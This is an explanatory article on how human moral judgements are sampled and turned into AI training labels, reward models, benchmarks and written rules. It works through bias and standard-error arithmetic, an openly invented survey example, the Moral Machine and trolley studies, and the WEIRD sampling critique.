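# Sampling and representativeness in collecting human moral judgements for AI

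## How moral judgements are collected and how they reach AI systems

A moral judgement is a person's answer about what is right, wrong or acceptable in a described case. Researchers and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) collect large numbers of these judgements to train AI systems, to test how those systems handle ethical questions and, in some cases, to write the rules that the systems should follow. A reference dataset is a set of recorded judgements that serves as the standard for this work. Most AI systems serve many more people than supplied the judgements, so it matters who the respondents were and how closely they resemble everyone else.

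Suppose a hospital has one free intensive-care bed. An eighty-year-old patient arrives first, and a thirty-year-old who is just as ill arrives ten minutes later. Is it acceptable for the doctor to give the bed to the younger patient? A respondent who answers yes or no has made a moral judgement, but neither answer shows whether the doctor would be acting rightly.

*Position* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate moral reasoning in AI, formally distinguishes two tasks. One is to predict P(j | q, π), the share of a population π that would give judgement j on question q. The other is to derive a judgement from a moral theory and justify it using the theory's principles. A system can succeed at either task while failing at the other. Sampling bears on the predictive task, because the share of people who give a judgement is always a share of some particular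 population, even if the dataset's makers don't name it.

### Ways of collecting judgements

In an interview, the interviewer questions one respondent at a time and may ask for reasons. In a survey, many people answer the same fixed questions, either on their own or through an interviewer. Evans, Lesage and colleagues (2026), in *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad*, combined the two methods for the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Interviewers questioned adults face to face in ten countries and by telephone in thirteen, while respondents in Australia and the United States belonged to standing panels. Respondents judged kinds of behaviour rather than dilemmas, and could call each one morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue.

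The answers varied more between countries on some questions than on others. In Sweden, 5% of adults called abortion morally unacceptable, compared with 93% in Indonesia. Disapproval of extramarital affairs varied less, from 53% in France to 92% in Indonesia and Turkey. A sample from one country could therefore be badly misleading about views on abortion elsewhere, and less so about affairs, but nobody could tell this from that sample alone.

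Some websites collect moral judgements from anyone who visits. The best known is the Moral Machine, where visitors chose whom a self-driving car should spare. On the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, users describe a personal conflict and others reply with standard abbreviations for verdicts such as "the writer was at fault" or "nobody was at fault". *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses 2,939 of these posts from the first three months of 2025 to test language models. Verdicts of this kind cost almost nothing to gather, but the people who post them are self-selected.

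Companies and research groups pay or ask annotators to label examples by reading short descriptions and recording a verdict on each. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that annotators' judgements become the "human preferences" that guide training, although project managers and clients often decide which values the work should prioritise. The instructions can therefore shape a label as much as the annotator does.

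### Four routes from answers to AI behaviour

The most direct route uses judgements as training labels. A developer gives the model a description of an action and trains it to produce the annotator's verdict. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, trained four language models on 251,334 judgements of everyday actions, each from a single annotator, so a response counted as correct if it matched one person's verdict. With a standard training method, the models favoured that verdict in roughly 69% to 78% of cases held back from training.

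Researchers also reuse moral labels. Li and colleagues took theirs from Social-Chemistry-101, a crowdsourced collection from 2020. That collection was already part of the 1.7 million examples behind Delphi, an early question-answering system for ethics, and *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) notes that Delphi's training data inherited the crowdworkers' judgements unchanged. Any slant in who annotated the collection could therefore have entered models twice, in 2021 and again in 2026.

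Preference comparisons take a less direct path. Annotators see two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one, and developers use the choices to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any reply a numerical score. They then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry formula, in which r(A) and r(B) are the scores of replies A and B:

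P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The two scores are equal if people split evenly, and the gap between them widens as the split becomes more lopsided. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the reward model as "the channel through which preferences enter post-training", the stage at which developers turn a general text predictor into a usable assistant. Developers can also build comparisons from web text without human annotators, for example by treating a passage's real continuation as better than one from another passage.

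In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), human annotators compare two replies and mark whether either leaks sensitive information, and a reward model trained on their answers scores new replies. Each training prompt had between two and six annotators, with a median of two. A comparison also discards much of what an annotator had in mind. Two annotators can prefer the same answer about the hospital bed for opposite reasons and cast identical votes. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes how training reduces a many-sided judgement to a single signal, so a model may learn a superficial pattern, such as favouring longer or more polite replies.

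Reference datasets can also serve as test benchmarks, fixed sets of questions on which researchers compare a model's answers with people's. For *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), three annotators from a pool of five labelled each item. Language models were then compared with the majority label, which two annotators were enough to decide. The paper treats this label as a practical reference point and "not as moral ground truth", a caution that is easy to overlook once a score appears in a ranking. A benchmark affects a model's behaviour only when a developer uses the scores to decide which version to release or what to correct.

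Finally, people's answers can change written rules. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible replies to each of a series of contested prompts. They did not comment on the Spec itself. An AI model ranked the same replies according to the Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Researchers, with help from another automated process, turned patterns of disagreement into proposed amendments to the Spec. Internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check the final proposals with the participants.

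Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, also published the criteria that participants in that study thought should be used to judge each reply, in a full version and a shorter one that keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. They warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant perspectives in the participant pool. An earlier project with OpenAI funding, *OpenAI x DFT*, gathered moral intuitions on topics such as how a chatbot should answer a request for abortion advice. Its sample of 500 participants was intended to represent the US population.

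Developers train and test models against written rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, so a change that began with survey answers can spread to the other routes. The public's part in writing such documents varies. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for the values of its Claude models and plays a crucial role in their training. The rules also change. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that on 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and that the company's current models do not yet fully reflect the new text.

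### Samples, random error and bias

On all four routes, a limited number of people answer on behalf of a larger group. The target population is everyone whose judgements the data are meant to represent. Researchers can rarely sample from it directly, so they use a sampling frame, which is the list, place or platform from which they take respondents. In a probability sample, every member of the frame has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Pew's US panel, for example, consists of randomly selected adults. Pew approached 4,045 of them for one survey and 3,605 (89%) responded, but that rate excludes anyone who had earlier declined to join the panel. A convenience sample consists of people who are easy to reach or who volunteer, as on the Reddit forum.

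Even a perfect probability sample will miss the true figure by some amount, because a different draw would have picked different people. This is random error. Its typical size is the standard error, which for a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p say yes, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so a researcher must quadruple the sample to halve the error. The size of the target population hardly matters unless the sample includes a large part of it. Pollsters usually publish a margin of error of about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. If random error were the only problem, ranges calculated this way would contain the true figure in about 95 of 100 repeated samples.

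Real surveys follow this pattern, with some loss of precision. Anthropic (2026) reported a margin of error of ±0.6 percentage points for a survey of 51,993 Americans about their attitudes to AI, and margins of up to ±9.1 points for individual states. The simple formula would give about ±0.4 points for the national sample. A simple random sample of roughly 27,000 people would produce the published margin, so 27,000 is the survey's approximate effective sample size. The loss probably comes from weighting, which counts some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population.

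Bias is error in a consistent direction, and collecting more answers does not remove it. Selection bias, the kind most relevant to sampling, arises when the people who answer differ from those who do not. Anthropic had earlier used its own interviewing tool to interview 81,000 Claude users, more people than its national survey reached, but the company could not have learned what non-users think by interviewing more users. Anthropic presents the national survey as its first chance to hear from non-users.

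The limitations OpenAI lists for its Spec study include a participant pool that was small relative to the global population and selection bias from requiring participants to read English. The language requirement is the more serious weakness, because even a sample of 100,000 English readers would leave out everyone who cannot read English. The pool's size relative to the population matters less, since a simple random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about ±3 points whether it represents a city or the world.

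### An invented dataset of 400 interviews

The following dataset is invented, with figures chosen for easy arithmetic. Five interviewers each ask 80 people in one region about the hospital bed, and record a yes or a no from all 400.

| Respondents | Interviews | Yes answers | Share saying yes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Men | 280 | 182 | 65% |
| Women | 120 | 90 | 75% |
| All | 400 | 272 | 68% |

The standard error is √(0.68 × 0.32 / 400), or about 2.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 63% to 73%. The formula assumes that the 400 answers are independent random draws, which is somewhat doubtful because there were only five interviewers.

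This case is invented, so the result can be compared with the true figures, which are almost never available in practice. Suppose the table's shares for men and women are exactly right for the region. Half of the region's people are men and half are women, so the true share is 70%, the midpoint of 65% and 75%. The interviewers found too many men, which lowered their result by two points. That error is smaller than the standard error, and the true share is well within the range of 63% to 73%.

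The AI system, however, will serve a much larger population, 10% of whom live in the region. Elsewhere, 50% of people say yes, so the true overall share is 0.10 × 70% + 0.90 × 50%, or 52%. The survey's 68% is 16 points too high, nearly seven standard errors. Restricting the survey to one region adds 18 points of error, and the surplus of men subtracts two.

Interviewing more people in the same proportions would make the result more precise but no closer to 52%. With 40,000 respondents, the standard error would fall to about 0.2 points and the 95% range would run from 67.5% to 68.5%. That range excludes the true figure for the whole population and now also the true figure for the region.

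The error would carry over into a reward model. Suppose a developer counts each yes as a vote for a reply that approves of the doctor's choice over one that disapproves. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 68% share would put the approving reply about 0.75 points ahead on the reward scale, while the true share of 52% would put it 0.08 ahead. Training on the regional answers would push a chatbot firmly towards approval, even though the people it serves are almost evenly divided on the question.

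## Deciding whose judgements the data should represent

The same answers to the invented hospital-bed survey were within two points of the true figure for the survey's own region but 16 points off the figure for everyone the AI system would serve. The size of the error depends on the target population, so a project has to choose that population before it can judge its data.

Users are often the easiest group to reach, and companies have an interest in what their customers think. But many systems also affect people who never use them. For example, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Moral Machine* is partly about the trade-off between the risk to pedestrians and the risk to a passenger in a self-driving car, and only the passenger is a user. A sample of car buyers could represent users well and still include few people who mostly walk.

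Citizens of one country are a natural group to sample when a national law or regulator will govern the system. The US sample in the *OpenAI x DFT* project would suit a US rule but is a narrow basis for a chatbot used around the world. A sample of citizens also leaves out outsiders, even though some of the citizens' judgements are about them. *Moral Learning* (Nichols, 2026) gives the example of the Mbuti, a people of the Congo rainforest, who think it wrong to steal from each other but acceptable to take from outsiders. A perfectly representative sample of Mbuti would reflect that view accurately but include none of the outsiders whose property was at risk.

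Humanity as a whole is the broadest target, and the hardest to sample because no list or platform covers everyone.

### The error of a one-region sample

Let w be the region's share of the target population, p_region the share of people in the region who say yes, and p_elsewhere the share who say yes in the rest of the target population. The true figure for the whole population is a weighted average:

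p_target = w × p_region + (1 − w) × p_elsewhere

A flawless survey of the region would find p_region. If someone uses that result as an estimate for the whole population, its error is

bias = p_region − p_target = p_region − w × p_region − (1 − w) × p_elsewhere

which simplifies to

bias = (1 − w)(p_region − p_elsewhere)

In the invented dataset, w is 0.10 and the two shares are 70% and 50%, so the bias is 0.9 × 20, or 18 points. The formula does not include the number of interviews, so the bias would still be 18 points with 40,000 interviews.

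A simple random sample of eight people from the whole target population would have a standard error of √(0.52 × 0.48 / 8), or about 18 percentage points. So 400 regional interviews, or even 40,000, would estimate the overall share about as accurately as eight random ones.

The table below keeps the region's answers fixed and changes only the target population. It assumes that 50% of people say yes everywhere outside the region and that users say yes at the same rate as their neighbours.

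| Target population | Share living in the region | True share saying yes | Error of a perfect regional survey |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Residents of the region | 100% | 70% | 0 points |
| Users at launch | 60% | 62% | +8 points |
| Citizens of the country | 25% | 55% | +15 points |
| Everyone the system will eventually serve | 10% | 52% | +18 points |
| Humanity | 1% | 50.2% | +19.8 points |

A developer who checked the data against users at launch would find an eight-point error. As the product spread, the error would grow to 18 points even if nobody changed their mind, so a dataset that was adequate for a local trial may not be two years later.

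### How far judgements differ between countries

A region's share of the population is usually easy to look up. The gap in judgements is harder to establish, because researchers have to ask the same question in many places. The 25-country Pew survey is useful because its samples were nationally representative. Evans and colleagues used answers from 28,333 adults outside the United States, interviewed between January and April 2025.

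Disapproval of abortion was 88 points higher in Indonesia than in Sweden. If a system served only those two countries and each counted equally (how much each should count is a separate weighting decision), even a perfectly representative sample of Swedes would understate overall disapproval by half that gap, or 44 points. Disapproval of extramarital affairs differed less between France (53%) and Indonesia (92%), so a French sample used to represent both countries would be 19.5 points too low.

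That is still a large error, but it would do less damage. A majority disapproved of affairs in all 25 countries, so a sample from any one of them would give the right majority view and only the wrong size, whereas on abortion a sample from the wrong country would reverse the verdict.

Some of the difference between countries may come from how Pew collected answers. Interviewers telephoned people in Sweden and France but met them face to face in Indonesia, and people may be less willing to voice an unpopular view in person. This is unlikely to explain much of an 88-point gap, but it could matter a good deal for a gap of five or ten points.

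People within a country also disagree, sometimes more often than people from different countries do. On Pew's figures, the chance that one of two randomly chosen French adults calls affairs unacceptable and the other does not is 2 × 0.53 × 0.47, or about 50%. For one French and one Indonesian adult, it is about 47%. In this case, knowing that two people come from different countries barely helps predict whether they will disagree. On abortion it helps much more, since two Swedes disagree about 10% of the time, and a Swede and an Indonesian about 89% of the time.

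Yet a sample from one place can be badly biased even when most disagreement is local. In the hospital-bed example, two people from the region disagree 42% of the time, while one person from the region and one from elsewhere disagree 50% of the time. This small difference goes with a bias of 18 points. A larger sample from the region would average out disagreements among the people who live there, but it wouldn't correct for how they differ from people elsewhere.

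### Which patterns recur in dilemmas

Pew asked about kinds of behaviour. Researchers who study dilemmas have mostly used versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people by causing the death of one. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers from 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine website, in ten languages and with at least 200 people from each country. Every participant judged three cases:

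- **Switch:** a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and a man can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one.
- **Loop:** the side track leads back towards the five, so diverting the boxcar saves them only because it hits the one person and stops.
- **Footbridge:** the man can stop the boxcar only by pushing a large person off a bridge and into its path.

On average across countries, 81% of participants chose to sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries.

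Earlier studies had less consistent results, probably because their samples were small. Awad and colleagues describe a project covering 19 countries in which Switch was more acceptable than Loop in 17, but the difference was statistically significant in only 11. The two countries where Switch was not more acceptable had a median of just 39 respondents per case. Small samples can also produce false differences. In one study Russians were less willing to sacrifice than a mixed group of Americans, Canadians and Britons, but a larger comparison of Russians and Americans did not reproduce the result.

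Support for sacrifice varied between countries, and for Footbridge the variation is hard to explain by chance. The drop in support from Loop to Footbridge varied more among countries with larger samples. If small samples had caused the variation, those countries should have given similar results.

Awad and colleagues connect support for sacrifice to relational mobility, meaning how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. Across the countries with data, the correlation between the two was 0.67 in Switch and 0.64 in Footbridge. They suggest that people who endorse sacrifice seem less trustworthy to others, which is a greater disadvantage where friends are hard to replace. That pressure might change what people believe or only what they are willing to say, and the study cannot distinguish between these possibilities. They also attribute the shared ordering to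 basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, a later paper that accepts the ordering as universal, objects that they offer no evidence for this claim.

Of the about 20,000 participants who completed an optional survey about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% had been to college. If the website attracted similar people in every country, the similarities between countries may be partly due to comparing young, educated internet users. The differences are somewhat more credible, since they appeared despite this shared background.

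*Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Hartanto and Tiong, 2022) reports a test in 45 countries of why people object to pushing one person to his death to save five. One possible reason is personal force, meaning that the pusher uses his own muscles against the victim. Another is intention, since the victim's death is the means of saving the five and not a side effect. Personal force made sacrifice less acceptable in the Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries. Earlier American research had found that force matters more when the death is a means. The evidence for this in the Eastern and Southern groups was inconclusive and depended on which respondents the researchers excluded. A developer could reasonably expect people in most places to dislike the push, but should be less confident that they dislike it for the same combination of reasons.

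Bago and colleagues found no strong link between trolley judgements and how collectivist or individualist a country is. Culture may have little influence on these judgements, or the measure of collectivism may have been poor. According to ResponseSource's 2026 press release *New study challenges traditional cultural ideas about collectivism*, the psychologist Thomas Talhelm argues that older collectivism scales mix general warmth towards others with concrete duties to family and friends. He measured the duties separately among 12,247 people in 100 countries. Africa and South Asia scored highest, while North America, Europe and Australia scored lowest. The new scale also predicted a moral judgement, whether people think someone should lie in court for a friend. Nobody appears to have checked whether it predicts answers to trolley problems.

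Both of the large trolley studies compared countries, and one can learn little about small or remote communities from country averages. PsyPost (2021), a psychology news site, reported a comparison of Canadians with the Yali, who farm in the highlands of Papua in Indonesia. Participants considered whether to push a falling tree onto one person to save five. The odds that a Yali participant would do so were 73% lower than for a Canadian. This is a difference in odds, so if, for example, 80% of Canadians would push the tree, about 52% of the Yali would.

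Many Yali participants explained that a dead person's relatives would be obliged to kill the person responsible, or at least one of that person's relatives or fellow villagers. To someone who expects this, pushing the tree may start a series of killings rather than exchange one life for five. The researchers gave both groups the same dilemma, but the groups were probably weighing different outcomes.

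### Who counts, and for how much

Trolley problems usually treat the possible victims as interchangeable, but many real decisions depend on whose interests matter more. Psychologists study this with the Moral Expansiveness Scale, on which participants sort 30 people, animals and other entities into four rings according to how much moral concern they think each deserves. *Does a forest matter more than a foreigner?* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study of these rankings among university students in 41 cultural groups. The study's preprint, *Exploring cultural and individual differences in the hierarchy of moral concern*, gives the number of participants as 6,665.

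Earlier work in a few English-speaking countries had found a typical hierarchy: family and friends first, then members of one's own group, then outsiders such as foreign citizens, then the environment, and finally criminals. On average across the 41 groups, 11 of the 13 rankings in that hierarchy held. Family came near the top and murderers at the bottom across most of the world, but only 21 of the 41 groups placed foreign citizens and political opponents above coral reefs and old-growth forests. Countries culturally closer to the United States had hierarchies more like the American one.

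A dataset built from American answers would therefore be a fair guide to whether people elsewhere put their families before strangers, but it would rank a foreigner and a forest in the wrong order for nearly half the groups. Every participant was a student, so the study gives stronger evidence of differences between cultures than of agreement, for the same reason as the Moral Machine data.

People within these groups also disagree a good deal. *Cross-Cultural Insights into Moral Expansiveness* combines student samples with nationally representative surveys of about 640,000 people. At least 25% of participants valued nature more than humans, and about 35% did the reverse, so neither view had a majority. Political outlook divides people on related questions. In *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019) found that liberals showed more concern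 than conservatives for friends relative to family and for the world relative to the nation. A national sample with too many liberals would distort the answers even if it included every region in the right proportion.

### The WEIRD argument and its critics

In *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan argued that behavioural scientists were making claims about all humans based on people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. They cited a survey of leading psychology journals which found that 96% of participants came from Western industrialised countries, which had about 12% of the world's population. Such narrow sampling matters if responses differ between societies, and the three researchers found substantial variation when they compared results on subjects from visual perception to fairness and moral reasoning. WEIRD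 participants were often at the extreme.

In the formula for bias, the argument is that w was small and p_region − p_elsewhere was large, the combination that produces the most bias. The same habit persists in computing research. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) cites counts in which 84% of papers from 2018 to 2022 at FAccT, a leading conference on the fairness of algorithms, focused on Western populations.

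The journal printed other researchers' replies alongside the 2010 article. Baumard and Sperber agreed that psychologists recruited too narrowly but warned that the experiments could be as odd as the participants. People in different societies may interpret an unfamiliar task differently, so different answers do not necessarily reveal different values. The reasons the Yali gave, recorded a decade later, fit this reply well. Rozin suggested that American students might show where the rest of the world was heading, since many societies were becoming more like theirs. Even if he was right, a developer needs to know what people think now. Gächter argued that the right participants depend on the research question, and that students can be excellent for testing a general theory or useful as a benchmark for comparing other groups.

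Later evidence supports part of the original argument. WEIRD participants seem to rank the three trolley cases in the same order as other people. But Americans are unusual, even among Western countries, in how readily they accept sacrifice. Awad and colleagues point out that studies comparing the United States with China or Japan may therefore have exaggerated the East-West difference.

The WEIRD label also combines five properties that do not always occur together. When Zhou and colleagues scored countries on all five, Japan and Taiwan ranked high despite not being Western. In the trolley data, those two were among the Asian countries least willing to sacrifice one person for several, close to China. Adding Japanese participants to an American sample might therefore change the result more than Japan's high ranking suggests. "Non-WEIRD" is an even looser category because it covers most of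 humanity, so a sample from one non-Western country can't be assumed to represent the others.

### Whether representativeness is the right aim

We have assumed so far that an AI system's reference data should match the judgements of its target population. One reasonable argument for this is that people have to live with the decisions such systems make or influence, and if nobody asks them, the developer's staff and clients will settle the contested questions by default. There is also a practical argument about trust, since the Max Planck Institute for Human Development suggests that studying people's moral views can help manufacturers and regulators understand what might undermine confidence in driverless cars. This is a reason to learn what the public thinks, but it does not show that a car should do whatever most people prefer.

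The Pew survey gives some reason to doubt that people want a system to share the average moral outlook of those around them. In it, 53% of US adults described the morality and ethics of their fellow Americans as bad, a higher share than in any of the other 24 countries. Those respondents might, however, trust other Americans' judgements more on particular cases.

A more serious objection is that a majority can favour something that violates the rights of a minority. In 2017 an ethics commission convened by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated and connected driving. Rule 9, on unavoidable accidents, prohibits any distinction between people by personal features such as age, sex or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids setting one victim off against another, although under the rule general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Visitors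 to the Moral Machine, by contrast, tended to spare younger people over older ones.

A better sample would not resolve that conflict. Even if a perfect survey of humanity found that 90% wanted cars to spare the young, Rule 9 would still forbid them to do so, because it rests on the claim that every person has equal standing whatever the majority thinks. Rule 9 does not apply to hospitals, but if a hospital adopted a similar rule for its intensive-care beds, the AI system's recommendation should be the same whether 52% or 68% of people favoured the younger patient.

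Zhou and colleagues looked for a similar tension in language models. They gave five models, including GPT-4 and the multilingual model BLOOM, questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. They measured how closely each model's answers matched those of WEIRD countries, and had three models judge whether the answers violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or regional charters from Asia, the Arab world and Africa. BLOOM and the Chinese model Qwen, which matched WEIRD countries less closely, were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violated human rights. Some models agreed, for example, that a husband should always know where his wife is.

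This is weak evidence that broader representation causes rights violations. The five models differed in size, training data and safety training as well as cultural outlook, and nobody retrained one model on a broader sample to see what changed. The judging models' ratings matched human checks 91% of the time, so a gap of 2% to 4% could come from judging errors that were more common for some of the five models than for others. All five models are also old by current standards. The study does show that a model can draw on more varied views and still endorse discrimination, so developers who use diverse sources still need to check the content.

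The objection is not a reason to prefer a WEIRD sample to a global one either. Majorities in rich democracies can also support rules that harm minorities, and Zhou and colleagues themselves mention Costa Rica as a country outside the WEIRD group with strong human-rights protections. It is more defensible to set some limits on grounds other than popularity, and to use representative judgements for the questions left open within them. Someone still has to decide where the limits lie, and people will disagree about that too. But if a developer publishes the limits, outsiders can criticise them, whereas limits hidden in the choice of respondents are hard to notice.

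Even where rights take priority over public opinion, a developer needs good sampling to know which rules go against that opinion and are likely to need explaining. Overall percentages can also hide the views of the people most at risk. A representative national sample of 1,000 will contain only about ten members of a group that makes up 1% of the population, and the standard error for a group of ten can be as large as 16 percentage points. If a question mainly affects that group, a project should interview many more of its members and report their answers separately.

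### When one region is enough

A sample from one region is adequate when that region is the target population, as it would be for a system that only local hospitals use. The sample still has to represent the region, and the invented survey did not quite do so because it included too many men.

It can also serve a wider population if the gap between places is small enough. Suppose a project can tolerate an error of m points. Rearranging the bias formula, the difference between the region and everywhere else must be no more than

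m / (1 − w)

Suppose a region passes as typical if its result is within five percentage points of the result for the whole target population. If the region holds 10% of that population, its result can differ from that of the remaining 90% by at most 5.6 points. If it holds 80%, the difference from the rest can be as large as 25 points. Researchers have to repeat this test for each question, because a region may be typical in its views on affairs and far from typical on abortion.

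Whose judgements are needed also depends on the claim the data will support. A developer who wants to test whether a model treats Footbridge as worse than Switch could reasonably rely on answers from one country, since the ordering held in all 42. The developer could not use those answers to estimate what percentage of people worldwide would accept the push. Answers from one region are also enough to find confusing wording or to show that a certain view exists. If 30 people in one town give a reason the developer had never considered, it is worth considering even if the town is unusual.

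The regional data alone cannot show that the gap is small, so some evidence has to come from outside the region. Collecting it need not be expensive. In the hospital-bed example, 100 interviews with randomly chosen people elsewhere would estimate p_elsewhere with a standard error of five points, easily enough to detect a 20-point gap. If the project then weighted the two groups by their shares of the population, 10% and 90%, the combined estimate would have a standard error of about 4.5 points and no regional bias.

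## Recruiting respondents and the limits of volunteers

In the hospital-bed example, 100 randomly chosen people from outside the region were enough to remove the regional bias. Recruiting a random sample like this is difficult, and many datasets of moral judgements come from people who happened to be nearby or who came across the survey themselves.

### Six ways of finding respondents

Recruitment methods differ mainly in how participants are selected. For a probability sample, researchers invite people at random, while in other methods the recruiter chooses participants or people volunteer.

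| Method | Who it tends to miss | Main cost | What the answers can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability sample | People who refuse or are never at home | Staff time spent pursuing the people drawn | Percentages for a whole population |
| Quota panel | People who would never join a survey panel | A fee for each completed questionnaire | Rough percentages, if panel members think like everyone else |
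| Crowdwork platform | People without the time, equipment or wish to do online tasks | Workers' pay and the platform's fee | Comparisons between versions of a question |
| Students | Older people and anyone who did not go to university | Very little | Early tests of whether an effect exists |
| Street or snowball recruitment | People who do not pass by, or whom no respondent knows | Recruiters' time | The range of views, including in groups that have no list |
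| Open website | People who never hear of the site or do not care for it | Building and running the site | Experiments with many variables, and comparisons among visitors |

Probability samples are expensive because the researcher has to pursue the particular people drawn. If someone is out, the interviewer has to try again and can't substitute a neighbour. People can still refuse, and refusals cause the same kind of error as sampling a single region. In the bias formula, w becomes the share who respond. Suppose 60% of the people drawn respond and 70% of them say yes, while 60% of those who don't respond would have said yes. The survey's result is then too high by 0.4 × 10 = 4 percentage points.

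A quota panel is a company's list of people who have signed up to answer surveys, usually for small rewards. The company invites members until it has the required number of people from each sex, age group and region. Quotas would have corrected the surplus of men in the invented survey, since 200 men and 200 women would give the region's true figure of 70%. But if panel members of both sexes said yes ten points more often than their neighbours, the same quotas would give 80%, even though the sample would still look balanced.

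People do short online tasks for pay on crowdwork platforms, where AI developers find many of their annotators. The cost rises with the number of respondents and the length of the task, so a five-minute questionnaire for 400 people takes about 33 hours of paid time. Regular workers may also have seen the trolley problem several times before, which makes them unusual in a way that researchers cannot detect from age and sex.

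Students and crowdworkers can be good participants in an experiment. If a researcher randomly gives half of them one wording and half another, the comparison is fair for those participants and may hold for other people too. The percentage who say yes is much less likely to generalize.

Street interviewers choose whom to approach, and a team outside a railway station on a weekday morning will meet mostly commuters. In snowball recruitment, each respondent suggests other people to recruit. This can be the only practical way to reach people who are not on any list, such as engineers who work on self-driving cars. But respondents tend to suggest colleagues and friends, who may well share their views.

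Visitors to an open website choose to take part, so researchers don't have to recruit them. Once the site is built, collecting another thousand answers costs almost nothing, which is how the Moral Machine could grow so large.

### The Moral Machine

The trolley results from 42 countries came from a side feature of the Moral Machine website. In the main feature, visitors judged what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and someone has to die. The site went online on 23 June 2016 and crashed half an hour later. Its builders, Awad and Dsouza, recall in *Inside the Moral Machine* that it was meant as a small companion to a paper on self-driving cars.

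They had modelled it on personality quizzes and designed it to encourage sharing. After each session, visitors saw which character they had spared most often and how their priorities compared with the average, and they could share this summary with friends. The site twice reached the front page of Reddit in October 2016. Later waves of visitors came from news coverage and from fans of people who filmed themselves playing it. The site was also very popular on Japanese Twitter and on VK, a Russian-language social network.

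*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues) analyses the 39.61 million decisions that the site had collected from 233 countries, dependencies and territories by December 2017. The decisions came from about 2.3 million people, according to *Reporting Summary* (Rahwan, 2018), a disclosure form for the journal that published the results. That is an average of about 17 decisions per person.

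A session consisted of 13 dilemmas. In each, the car could stay on course or swerve, and either choice killed between one and five characters and spared another group. There were 20 possible characters, including a baby, a doctor, a homeless person and a dog. One dilemma in each session was entirely random. The other twelve covered six contrasts, with two dilemmas on each:

- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
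- younger or older characters
- women or men
- physically fit or less fit characters
- higher or lower social status

In these dilemmas, the website also randomly varied which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. This gives 25,594,686 possible dilemmas, not counting the entirely random ones, according to the supplement to *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018).

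Awad and colleagues estimated nine effects, one for each of the six contrasts and three circumstances, using conjoint analysis, which separates the influence of features that vary at the same time. For example, they estimated the effect of age by subtracting the share of cases in which visitors spared the older group from the share in which visitors spared the younger group. The website randomly assigned whether characters were passengers and whether they were crossing legally, so younger characters were no more likely than older ones to have either feature, and the influence of these features cancelled out on average.

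Visitors had to spare exactly one of two groups, a design that critics dispute. They spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%, so the effect of age, which is the difference between the two shares, was 0.49. The effect of staying on course was only 0.06, which means that visitors chose to stay on course 53% of the time.

The researchers compared passengers with pedestrians only in dilemmas that had no crossing signals. Passengers can't jaywalk, so pooling all the dilemmas would have mixed the preference for pedestrians over passengers with the preference for people who obey the law.

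The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also tended to favour people crossing legally and, more weakly, women, athletes and executives.

The standard error of the age effect was 0.0008, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.488 to 0.492. The website assigned dilemmas at random, which makes the comparison between young and old characters fair. But its visitors were not a random sample, so the estimate's precision applies only to people like them.

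In October 2016, four months after the launch, the team added an optional survey on age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. Awad and colleagues analysed the answers of 492,921 users, about one in five of the total. Most were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Rahwan gives a higher count of 586,000 users with demographic information, 27% of them women. Nobody knows how closely the other visitors resembled those who completed the survey.

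### Three clusters of countries

To compare countries, Awad and colleagues used the 130 that had at least 100 respondents each. They calculated the nine effects for every country and put them on a common scale, so that each score showed how far a country was above or below the average. An algorithm then joined the most similar countries into groups, and the most similar groups into larger ones. Three large clusters emerged:

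- **Western:** North America and many European countries.
- **Eastern:** Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, among others.
- **Southern:** Latin America, along with France and some territories with French influence.

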